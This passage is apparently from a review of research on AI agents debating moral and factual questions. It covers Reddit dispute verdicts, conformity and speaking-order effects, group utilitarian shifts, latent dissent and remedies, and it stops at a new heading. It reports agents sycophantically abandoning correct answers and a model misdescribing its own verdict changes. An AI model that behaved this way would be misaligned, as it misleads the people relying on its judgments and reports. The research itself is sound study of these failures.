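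The revision rates in the table are shares of all 1,000 disputes, including those that ended at once. When the opening verdicts differed, Gemini changed its verdict 89% of the time against GPT-4.1, and Claude 83%. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 9% of its disagreements with Claude and about 1% of those with Gemini. Claude most often moved from blaming both sides to blaming only the other party. Gemini often shifted all the blame from the poster to the other party.

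If a developer used the agreed verdicts as training labels, at least 96% of the labels from GPT-4.1's discussions with Claude, and 99% of those from its discussions with Gemini, would be GPT-4.1's opening verdicts, because GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict. The second model would mainly remove the disputes on which it still disagreed after four rounds. The dataset might look like the joint judgment of two companies' models while containing little that GPT-4.1 couldn't have supplied alone.

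### Answering in turn

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also had the models speak one after another, so that later speakers saw the verdicts already given in that round. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of discussions ended in the first round. With the order reversed, only about 40% did. When Gemini spoke second, it agreed immediately with either partner roughly 90% of the time.

GPT-4.1 was therefore the model least likely to change its verdict when the models answered simultaneously, and the most likely to agree with the other model when they took turns. If Claude answers first and GPT-4.1 immediately agrees, the label is Claude's verdict, whereas in the simultaneous format it is nearly always GPT-4.1's. The two opened with different verdicts on 339 disputes in the simultaneous format, so the choice of format could affect the labels of up to a third of the dataset.

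To separate these tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to the results of all the debates. It estimates how much each language model generally favors each verdict and how well each verdict suits the particular dispute. It also estimates inertia, the pull of a language model's own verdict from the previous round, and conformity, the pull of each earlier appearance of a verdict in the discussion. It estimates conformity separately for previous rounds and for the current one.

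The table shows how much each of these multiplies the odds of giving a verdict:

| Model | It gave this verdict last round | Each appearance in previous rounds | Each appearance earlier in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 | 1.29 | 8.68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.49 | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 1.01 | 5.21 |

Suppose each model had a 20% chance of saying that neither side was at fault. If another agent has just given that verdict in the same round, the chance rises to 68% for GPT-4.1 and 57% for Gemini, but only to 21% for Claude. In a more complex version of the statistical model, which fits the data better, a language model's tendency to keep its own verdict is also stronger when others have given the same verdict.

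The name "conformity" suggests that the models ignored one another's reasons, which the estimates can't establish. Every verdict came with an explanation, so some of this pull may be persuasion. But the timing is hard to explain by persuasion alone. GPT-4.1 and Claude matched on 66% of disputes without seeing each other's answers and on nearly 90% when GPT-4.1 read Claude's answer first. Reading Claude first thus removed around 70% of their disagreements. When GPT-4.1 read Claude's arguments after giving a verdict of its own, it changed its mind in only 9% of them. If the quality of the arguments were decisive, it should matter much less whether GPT-4.1 had already answered. (Later experiments test the causes of conformity more directly.)

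When all three models spoke in turn, nearly every discussion ended in agreement, but the speaking order still affected the verdict. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, over 70% of disputes ended with a verdict that the other party was at fault. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

### The trip to Disneyland

One of the printed debates shows how the order could change a label. A 28-year-old British man refuses to go to Disneyland in Florida with his girlfriend, who has been there twice and calls the trip a dealbreaker. He doesn't want to visit the United States, thinks adults shouldn't go to Disneyland without children, and would have to spend savings meant for moving house.

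Gemini spoke first and blamed the girlfriend for making an unreasonable demand. Claude said that neither was at fault, because they wanted different things. GPT-4.1 then began its explanation with "I agree with Agent 2", meaning Claude. Gemini kept its verdict for another round, blamed both partners in the third because the man hadn't looked for a compromise, and agreed with the other two in the fourth, so the final label was "neither at fault".

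Suppose GPT-4.1 had answered before Claude. The published debate doesn't show which verdict it would give on its own, so assume it would favor "neither" over "the girlfriend" by two to one. In the actual order, it saw one verdict of each kind, and their effects canceled out. In the new order, it would see only Gemini's verdict, which multiplies the odds of blaming the girlfriend by 8.68. Those odds would rise from 1:2 to 8.68:2, a probability of about 81%.

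| Speaking order | Likely verdicts in the first round | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4.1 (actual) | Girlfriend, neither, neither | Neither at fault |
| Gemini, GPT-4.1, Claude | Girlfriend, girlfriend, neither | Girlfriend at fault |

The couple's situation and the models are the same in both rows. If the developer waited for full agreement instead of taking a majority, Claude might still persuade the others, but it would start outnumbered two to one. It would be fairer to run the discussion in every order and keep only the labels that come out the same each time, although with three models this takes six discussions instead of one.

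The debate also illustrates why the models' explanations of what changed their verdicts are unreliable. In the last round, Gemini wrote that it was "reverting" to the verdict that neither party was at fault, although it had never given that verdict before.

### Which values the models mentioned

Discussion could also change the reasons behind a verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. GPT-4.1 appealed more often to personal autonomy, boundaries and honesty, while Claude and Gemini put more weight on empathy, constructive dialogue and reconciliation.

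The researchers measured how similar two explanations were by dividing the number of values that appear in both by the number that appear in either. Two explanations that each cite five values and share three score 3/7, or 0.43. Claude and Gemini's average score rose from 0.27 to 0.43 when they first disagreed but later reached the same verdict, and only from 0.27 to 0.31 when they never agreed. The other pairs showed a similar contrast. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's language of personal liberty after changing their verdicts, while GPT-4.1 most often adopted empathy from Claude.

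The models may have persuaded one another about what mattered, but the same pattern would appear if a model changed its verdict first and then wrote a justification to fit. A model has to justify whatever verdict it gives, and a justification for saying the poster was within their rights is likely to mention autonomy. The value labels are also somewhat subjective. On 100 explanations, a human annotator's lists overlapped with Gemini's by only 0.53 on the same scale.

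Either way, a developer who trains on explanations as well as verdicts would have a dataset with more of the value language that goes with the winning verdict and less of the language the other model started with.

### Instructions can matter as much as arguments

When Sachdeva and van Nuenen changed the standard prompt to make consensus as important as the correct verdict, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict about five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini. It still did so in only about 15% and 11% of disputes, respectively. Failures to agree fell from 17.4% to 7.3% between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, but rose slightly between Claude and Gemini. When two models answer at the same time, each can switch to the other's verdict, leaving them still in disagreement.

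A prompt that stressed empathy raised the share of GPT-4.1's messages that appealed to empathy from about 25% to 48%. A developer can therefore influence how readily agents agree and which values they cite without adding any fact or argument about the dispute.

The debate prompt alone changed Gemini's verdicts, before it had read any other answer. When Gemini judged the disputes alone, it blamed only the other party in 27% of them and both sides in 25%. In the opening round of a simultaneous debate, the figures were 51% and 7%. Its solo and opening verdicts matched 54% of the time, compared with about 86% for GPT-4.1. A researcher who compared Gemini's solo verdicts with its final ones would therefore attribute to the discussion changes that the prompt had caused.

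Models also change some verdicts when they are asked the same question again. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models about 2,939 disputes from the same forum and months, without discussion. When they repeated a question, the verdict changed 3.9% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 6.2% for Claude 3.7. Claude revised its verdicts after discussion far too often for this variation to explain, but GPT-4.1's rare revisions against Gemini were no more frequent than its changes when a question was repeated.

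In the same experiments, moving the instructions, unchanged, from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts on 100 unaltered posts. Reading Claude's objections changed GPT-4.1's verdict in 9% of their disagreements. The samples and settings differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give little support to the idea that a verdict must be firmly grounded if it survives discussion.

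The exact rates probably don't apply to current models. Sachdeva and van Nuenen themselves call the models in the debates outdated, developers have since replaced all of them, and their verdict patterns had already shifted noticeably from those of the models the two researchers tested earlier. Each debate was also run only once, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single label. Some evidence suggests that longer reasoning doesn't solve the underlying problem. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave disputes to four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and changes of format still altered 19.4% of the verdicts.

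### The commenters as a standard

In the debate experiment, Sachdeva and van Nuenen used the Reddit comments only to select the disputes. They didn't check whether the models' final verdicts were closer to the commenters' views than the opening ones, so the Reddit verdicts don't show whether discussion improved the models' answers.

The available comparisons with human commenters use answers that models gave separately, without discussion. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had seven older models judge 10,826 posts. Individual models differed a good deal from the commenters and from one another, but the seven combined came fairly close to the commenters' consensus. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared the full spread of opinion on 1,618 dilemmas. The models matched the commenters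 well when the commenters largely agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, even a panel of different models missed the share of people who found the behavior acceptable by about 30 percentage points, as if the panel had split 80 to 20 where commenters split evenly. A panel therefore starts furthest from the commenters on the disputes that most need discussion.

Models that move closer to these commenters' views do not necessarily move closer to the public's. The commenters chose to spend time on one forum, and they usually hear only the poster's side. According to a survey reported by Vice, 63% of the forum's subscribers identify as female and just under 70% have never married, which could affect how they judge disputes between spouses. The forum's official verdict has an even narrower basis, since it comes from the single comment with the best balance of upvotes and downvotes.

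### Groups that accept more harm

The Reddit debates show that discussion can change verdicts, but the direction of the change depends on which models take part and in what order. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found a more consistent shift when copies of the same model discussed classic moral dilemmas. They tested GPT-4.1 and five open models.

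In the solo condition, an agent read a dilemma and rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to cause harm for a greater benefit. In the group condition, two or three copies discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work toward a shared judgment. Each then gave a final rating in private, which reduces the pressure to go along with the others. The researchers ran every trial three times.

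Some of the dilemmas were "personal", such as pushing someone to their death to save five others, and others were "impersonal", such as flipping a switch with the same result. In personal dilemmas, groups rated the harmful action as more acceptable than lone agents did, while ratings in impersonal dilemmas didn't change significantly. Averaged over all six models, discussion raised the log-odds of a higher rating by 0.594, which multiplies the odds by 1.8. If a lone agent rated such an action 5 or more in 30% of trials, an agent from a group would do so in about 44%. Pairs and trios didn't differ significantly.

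| Model | Increase in log-odds, group over solo | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 (significant only in trios) | 1.8 |

Human groups also become more utilitarian, meaning more willing to break a moral rule for a greater total benefit. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a study by Rokosz and colleagues, which found that this happened only because people in groups gave more weight to consequences, not because they cared less about moral rules or were more willing to act. Other human studies suggest that being with others makes such decisions less stressful, but this explanation has no obvious equivalent in a language model.

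Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the causes of the shift differ between models. On a questionnaire about utilitarian attitudes, for five of the six models, groups became more willing to use harm as a means to an end. GPT-4.1 groups became more accepting of rule-breaking specifically when it produced the best outcome.

The evidence for what causes the shift is less clear than the evidence that it happens. Keshmirian and colleagues write that groups showed more impartial concern for everyone's welfare, but their table gives negative values for most models on that measure. On the same test that Rokosz and colleagues used, the only significant change across all the models was greater approval of actions that both had the best outcome and respected the moral rule. Keshmirian and colleagues acknowledge that this overall pattern resembles the human one.

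Because every group consisted of copies of one model, the shift can't have come from combining models with different opinions. Averaging the copies' separate ratings would have matched the solo level, apart from chance. Training a model on such groups' final ratings would therefore teach it to accept direct harm more readily than the model that produced the ratings. Testing that original model alone, as most safety evaluations do, wouldn't reveal the difference.

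It is unclear whether discussion with other agents caused the shift. The solo agents gave their ratings without going through six rounds, so the groups had both other agents to talk to and far more text to consider. A single agent that reconsidered the dilemma for six rounds might have shifted just as much. Whether the shift is a fault depends on one's moral theory, since a committed utilitarian could regard it as an improvement.

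### When discussions run long

Six rounds may also be too many for ethical questions. In earlier experiments, reported in *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, Becker (2024) had agents discuss tasks ranging from translation to multiple-choice questions about ethics. Discussion could improve ethical answers, and giving the agents expert personas helped. But performance fell as discussions went on, for every type of task except questions that require a multi-step strategy. Becker calls the decline on ethical questions "alignment collapse".

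"Worse" here means further from a human-written answer key, so the finding applies most clearly to questions that have an accepted answer. The models are also older than those in the Reddit debates. Becker found that agents take longer to agree on difficult examples, so a simple comparison of long and short discussions would exaggerate the harm from length. He also found that agents that write longer messages can dominate a discussion, much as Anthis and colleagues later found in their simulated budget debates.

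Agents in Becker's experiments often agreed within two turns, so a low limit on the number of rounds would lose few of the easy labels. The limit matters mainly for hard questions, which will get the longest discussions if a developer lets agents talk until they all agree. Neither Becker's results nor the Disneyland debate gives much reason to think that a fourth round of argument produces a better label than the first.

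## Why models come to agree

Two agents can agree on a verdict for four different reasons, and the transcripts may look similar in each case. Suppose both recommend a private talk with a coworker who takes credit for shared ideas. Both may have started with that verdict. One may have switched to it after reading a good argument. One may have conformed, adopting the other's verdict regardless of the reasons given for it. Or one may have started with a different verdict because of its persona, then drifted to the verdict its underlying model tends to give, as it would have without a partner.

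Agreement comes from deliberation only if the agents persuaded each other with reasons. If they agreed from the start, the developer could have skipped the discussion. If they conformed, the label depends on which agent spoke first or which side had more agents. Drift leads to the answer the model would have given if asked directly, but takes longer.

To separate these causes, researchers can have the same agent answer again under different conditions:

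| What the agent sees before it answers | What a match with the others suggests |
|---|---|
| Only the question | Similar views at the start |
| The question and its own earlier answer | Drift, or an unstable answer |
| The others' verdicts as well | Conformity |
| The others' verdicts and reasons | Persuasion, if the verdicts alone had no effect |

The separation is imperfect because another agent's verdict can itself be evidence if that agent is likely to know better, and a written reason can persuade because it is long or confidently worded. A stricter test therefore also includes bad reasons.

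### Similar answers before any discussion

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests like those real users make, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They used text embeddings to score how similar two answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

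These scores overstate the effect because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. But the pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time, from 15 newer models, compared it to a river. Nobody has collected matching answers from people, who may also favor that comparison.

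Models that tend to use the same metaphor could still disagree about who is to blame in a quarrel. In the Reddit debates, the opening verdicts of models from different companies matched only modestly more often than expected by chance. This is some evidence against strong convergence among models on contested moral questions, but it doesn't apply to the many systems whose agents are all copies of one model.

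### Drift toward the model's own leaning

Giving copies of the same model different personas is supposed to make them disagree, but the disagreement may not last. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents, which then debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Another agent was told only that it was an American, so its views served as a measure of the model's own leaning. Every agent privately rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10 before the debate and after each round.

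In the debates Taubenfeld and colleagues ran, the partisan agents moved toward the neutral agent, which hardly moved. When the neutral agent leaned to one side, the partisan on the other side moved the most. The partisans still moved in the same direction without the neutral agent, so its arguments alone don't explain the shift. Even two Republican agents debating each other became more moderate, whereas people tend to become more extreme in like-minded company.

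In a further experiment, the researchers changed a small Mistral model's leaning by training it on a partisan agent's answers to political questions. Agents with unchanged life stories then shifted toward the new leaning. This is good evidence that the model largely determines where a debate ends up. However, these models are old, and the agents rated their own attitudes. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, a 2025 follow-up, warns that such self-ratings can amplify a model's biases.

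Every agent in these debates also had a partner, so the experiment can't show how far an agent would drift alone. (A later experiment with simulated citizens tests this with a sealed monologue, in which an agent sees only its own turns.)

### Verdicts and reasons tested separately

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, come closest to the full experiment. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions. It saw no other answers, the others' answers alone, or the others' answers with their reasoning. Every condition started from the same first answer, which gives 5,200 cases:

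| What happened | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The agent changed its answer without seeing the others' | 37.0% |
| It adopted another agent's answer after seeing the answers alone | 18.5% |
| It did so only after seeing the reasoning | 9.4% |
| It responded in some other way | 2.8% |
| It never changed its answer | 32.4% |

Each case counts only in the first row that it fits, so an agent that changed its answer without seeing the others counts in the top row, whatever it did in the other conditions.

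The largest group of changes happened without a partner. In a simple before-and-after comparison, many of them would have looked like effects of the discussion. Bare answers accounted for about twice as many changes as reasoning did. Some of those changes may be chance, because GPT-4o doesn't always give the same answer to an identical question. The share that changed without a partner ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

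Reasoning didn't reliably lead agents to the truth, either. Of the 487 answer changes that required reasoning, 146 corrected a mistake, 166 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. Individual accuracy on the disputed questions was 42.2% when agents merely reconsidered and 45.9% when they had the other agents' reasoning. But the majority vote over all the questions was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions.

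Hao and colleagues also ran the stricter test, with bad reasons. They took 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, told each model that it had previously given the correct answer, and showed it one peer with a wrong answer. The table gives the share of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer:

| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
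| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that didn't solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong explanation | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Content had some effect on all three models, since a specific explanation changed their answers more often than general text did. DeepSeek even became less likely to adopt the wrong answer when the text was empty. GPT-4o, by contrast, adopted it in most cases without any explanation. The rates would be lower in ordinary debates, because the researchers chose vulnerable cases. The longer texts may also have had an effect through length alone.

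### What remains inside an agent that gives in

An agent that gives in to its peers may still process the question as it did before. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested this with factual questions that have an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to identify first Spain and then Madrid. After the model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and nobody in the conversation mentioned Spain.

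Just before the model answered again, the researchers examined its internal activity with the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words a model is poised to produce. They measured how often the original middle step ranked among the top 100 words in the model's vocabulary, then subtracted the rate for an unrelated name. A score of 0 means no trace of the step beyond chance. The scores below are only for agents that gave in. The researchers also repeated the experiment with the agent's earlier answer hidden, and with no earlier answer at all.

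| Model | Gave in: own answer visible | Gave in: answer hidden | Gave in: no earlier answer | Trace: answer visible | Trace: answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

When their earlier answers were hidden from them, agents in all four models stated the majority's answer while still representing a step toward their own. Because they could not reread their earlier answers, they must have worked out the step again from the question.

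Ni and Zou then strengthened the internal signal for the original step. In the smaller Qwen model, this restored the original answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they strengthened the signal for an unrelated name. The effect was weaker in the larger Qwen and absent in the other two models. Ni and Zou caution that a model can represent a step without believing it. Taking a vote based on internal activity was also no more reliable than using stated answers. After one round of free debate among copies of the smaller Qwen, the most common stated answer was right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for the most common answer inferred from internal activity.

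Models can also come to believe a claim without endorsing it in discussion. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a few agents kept repeating a planted falsehood, and the others adopted it privately far more often than they endorsed it in the discussion.

A moral judgment rarely depends on a single fact like "Spain", so this method can't easily show whether an agent that accepts a private talk still represents the case for a public challenge. The results do show that an agent's final statement can fail to reflect how it processes the question.

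### Sycophancy between agents

Researchers usually study sycophancy, or excessive agreement, in conversations between a model and a user. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) extend the term to an agent that puts harmony with other agents ahead of its task. The researchers looked at debates in which the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right, and counted how often the agents did not all end up right.

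With two agents, this happened in 55% to 63% of such debates on difficult exam questions and in 80% to 86% on common-sense questions. If the agents always agreed eventually and a coin toss decided who gave way, the figure would be 50%. The measure also counts lasting disagreement as a failure, so this comparison is a little unfair. With three agents, the rates fell to between 27% and 52%.

Yao and colleagues blame sycophancy because agents that more often abandoned right answers also got higher sycophancy scores from GPT-5-mini, with a correlation of 0.90. But the two measures overlap, because GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for agents that changed their answers to match the others without independent reasoning.

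Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, provide cleaner evidence that discussion can produce agreement without improving answers. Teams of ten identical small models either debated, revised their answers alone, or read reasoning about unrelated problems. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B after three rounds:

| Condition | Agreement, math | Team accuracy, math | Agreement, science and logic | Team accuracy, science and logic |
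|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 83.5% | 58.8% | 90.1% | 60.7% |
| Revision alone | 73.0% | 61.0% | 81.7% | 66.7% |
| Unrelated reasoning | 71.4% | 63.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |

A developer who chose among these teams by how much they agreed would pick the least accurate condition in both subjects. On the math problems, though, debate made copies of Ministral agree less, apparently because the extra text disrupted their reasoning, and their accuracy also fell.

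### Opinions that barely move

Except for the partisan debates, these discussion experiments used questions with known answers. They show that models can conform, but not how often they do so on value questions. Even telling a harmful change of answer from a helpful one requires an answer key.

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had AI agents debate 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. The agents ran on models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and Qwen3.8-27B. Before each turn, an agent received an instruction to seek common ground, an instruction to test the other agent's position hard, or neither. It then replied, rated its agreement with the other agent's message and gave its current answer to the survey question.

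The instructions greatly affected how much the agents said they agreed. Depending on the group, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement under the friendly instructions, compared with 10% to 19% under the hostile ones. But in debates between two agents, agents changed their answer in only 4% to 5% of turns, and an agent's last answer matched its first in 92% to 97% of cases.

When a system detects consensus from what agents write, as GPT-4o-mini does in *Learning to Negotiate*, a change of tone could raise the measured agreement without changing any agent's view. The agents rarely changed their answers, but this doesn't prove that they were resistant to persuasion, because two agents that begin with the same answer have little reason to switch. In the printed debate about university education, both agents rejected the statement from the start and argued only about the reasons.

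Arguments had some effect. In one test, Qian asked agents to rate their own earlier statement from 1 to 7 after reading either the other agent's argument or neutral filler of similar length. When both agents were mildly disagreeing, Qwen3.8-27B rated its statement 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument. Another model, Inkling, barely changed its ratings. Most of the agents that switched answers did so right after conceding to an objection. In one case, an agent switched after the other pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which is the kind of change that deliberation should produce.

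These results seem to conflict with the Reddit debates, where Gemini usually gave way to GPT-4.1. But the two experiments used different models and questions, and the Reddit finding covers only cases where the two models disagreed. Neither experiment establishes a general rate of conformity on value questions.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Asking each agent for an independent first answer is easy, and it helps to keep that answer visible to the agent. In the experiment by Ni and Zou, agents in three of the four models gave in to their peers less often when they had answered first and could still see their answer. The smaller Qwen gave in 8% of the time, compared with 62% when it answered only after its peers. Llama gave in more often, so developers would need to test their own model. The order effects in the Reddit debates are consistent with the main result for GPT-4.1, which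 rarely changed its position after stating one.

Hiding identities is meant to stop agents from deferring to a particular speaker. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites evidence that models comply more with high-status personas, which is a reason to try it. Hao and colleagues mention anonymous messages among the proposed remedies but tested a different one. Anonymity wouldn't hide how many agents hold each view. It could also backfire if it keeps an agent from recognizing its own earlier answer, since the smaller Qwen gave in more often when that answer was hidden, 89% of the time.

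Hao and colleagues tested an instruction to think independently as a remedy for conformity. They gave it in the 20% of cases where the agent seemed most likely to follow the others. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. When the researchers used the answer key to select agents that had started out right and were at high risk of conforming, the same instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points, but value questions have no answer key with which to make that selection.

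Mixing different models has had modest effects. In Yao and colleagues' two-agent exam debates, pairing Qwen with Llama instead of another Qwen lowered the failure rate from 63% to 55%, but accuracy also fell, from 66.6% to 65.8%. On Qian's opinion questions, mixed groups expressed more disagreement than copies of one model but changed their answers about as rarely. Under hostile instructions, 44% of the mixed groups' replies in two-agent debates leaned toward disagreement, compared with 12% for copies of one model.

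Instructing models to disagree has done little to change opinions. When Qian secretly told one agent to oppose a second agent's main conclusion, the second changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates. Yao and colleagues tried roles ranging from a "peacemaker" to a "troublemaker" on common-sense questions. Accuracy for a Qwen model and a Llama model was 81.0% without roles and ranged from 79.0% to 82.1% with them, and was highest with two troublemakers.

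### When discussion helps

Debate sometimes helped in the same experiments. Two Qwen models and a Llama model answered 73.0% of the difficult exam questions correctly after debating, while the better model alone scored 66.5%. Some of that gain may come from having three votes, since voting explained most of the benefit in *Debate or Vote*.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, make a stronger case for discussion. Two different models looked for mistakes in GPT-4's answers, under one of three sets of instructions. They could compete to convince a judge, try to agree, or supply evidence that the other had missed and check each other's claims. In the last version, the judge received their remaining disagreements along with the evidence. The scores run from 0 to 100 and emphasize finding every mistake:

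| Method | GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini with Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Competing | 62.1 | 42.9 |
| Seeking consensus | 82.1 | 76.9 |
| Sharing evidence | 83.5 | 79.4 |

Sharing evidence helped when the partners were about equally good. It also beat repeated sampling from a single model with the same amount of compute, so the gain didn't come only from more attempts. With the weaker partner, every kind of discussion did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone, but seeking consensus lowered performance more than sharing evidence did. Chen and colleagues explain that agents who want to agree drop the disagreements that would have been most useful to the judge.

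In a test that comes closer to values, they gave harmful requests to two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how often the requests succeeded. With two model calls per request, the rate was about 14% for each model alone, 20% when the two sought consensus and zero when they shared evidence. A system that refused everything would also score zero, so the result doesn't show that the models had become better at judging which requests to refuse.

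## How well model panels match human labels and cultural norms

The most favorable evidence for training on models' verdicts comes from comparisons with human labels. On some labeling tasks, recent models agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. The implications for value questions depend on how researchers measure agreement, and the usual measures favor a panel that always sides with the majority.

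### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two annotators give the same label, but this can be high by chance. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) each judged whether 100 texts dealt with commercial issues. Pairs of them agreed on 90% of the texts on average. But few texts fit the category, so random labels in the same proportions would have agreed on about 84%.

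Kappa, the measure used earlier for the Reddit verdicts, subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and can handle several annotators. For the commercial texts, alpha was only 0.37. It was slightly higher, 0.41, for a gun control question on which the same three people agreed just 72% of the time.

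Neither correction shows whether a panel ever expresses a minority view. Suppose ten people judge each of ten workplace dilemmas. In five dilemmas, seven people recommend a private talk and three a public challenge. In the other five, the numbers are reversed. A panel of models that gives the majority verdict every time never expresses the view of the other three people.

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
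|---|---|---|
| Panel and the majority label | 100% | 1.00 |
| Panel and a randomly chosen person | 70% | 0.40 |
| Two randomly chosen people | 53% | 0.07 |

The panel agrees with people more often than people agree with one another, but it reproduces none of the 30 minority answers. A panel that gave the two answers in the same proportions as people do would represent the population better but score lower, matching the majority label 70% of the time and a random person's answer 58% of the time.

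### Debates about etiquette in 75 countries

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on NormAd-ETI, a collection of about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries. For each story, a model classifies the characters' behavior as fitting the local etiquette, violating it or doing neither.

The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs. Ki and colleagues say that the benchmark is based on community interviews involving translators, and that community experts, religious leaders and academics validated it. Each correct answer therefore records whether the behavior follows a written rule, not how many people in the country accept that rule. For example, if the rule is that guests take off their shoes, the correct answer stays the same even if half the country no longer accepts the rule.

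The researchers formed all 21 possible pairs from seven small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both models in a pair received the country, the relevant rule and the story. They answered separately, commented on each other's answers and then answered again. If they still disagreed, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 decided.

| Set-up | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One small model without the rule | 48.6% |
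| One small model with the rule | 66.9% |
| One small model that reflects on its own answer | 68.9% |
| One small model after a debate | 71.7% |
| Two small models, with the larger model settling disputes | 76.3% |
| The larger model alone, with the rule | 79.2% |

Debate improved a small model's accuracy by nearly five percentage points, more than twice the gain from reflecting alone, which is evidence that models can correct one another on questions about social norms. But reading the rule improved accuracy by 18 points, so most of the improvement came from information that people had supplied. As in BARRED, the models debated how to apply a rule that people had already chosen.

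Ki and colleagues emphasize that debate lets small models perform comparably to the larger model, but the larger model also judged the debates. Both small models were right in 63.7% of cases after debating, and the judge's decisions on the remaining disputes brought the total to 76.3%. Two of the 21 pairs did slightly better than the larger model, at 79.7%, but using the larger model alone would usually have been more accurate. One small model reached 79.5% after a debate, before the judge intervened, which is a fairer sign of what debate can do, though most small models remained well below that.

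The gains were fairly even across cultures. The researchers divided the accuracy for each cultural group by the accuracy for English-speaking countries, which was the highest on average, so a score of 1 means equal accuracy. Debate raised the average score from 0.960 for single models with the rule to 0.972. Scores rose from 0.931 to 0.950 for Orthodox Europe and from 0.937 to 0.952 for African-Islamic countries, but hardly changed for Confucian countries. The rule again made more difference than debate, since the average without it was 0.905.

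These models had no cultural roles. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) describes a system that assigns them through personas, which include a typical occupation, life experiences and priorities such as family harmony. After the first round, the system also instructs each agent to look for common ground and turn culture-specific details into general principles. Such agents could easily agree that guests should respect their hosts but lose the detail about shoes, which a visitor to the country needs to know.

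### Where models match people well

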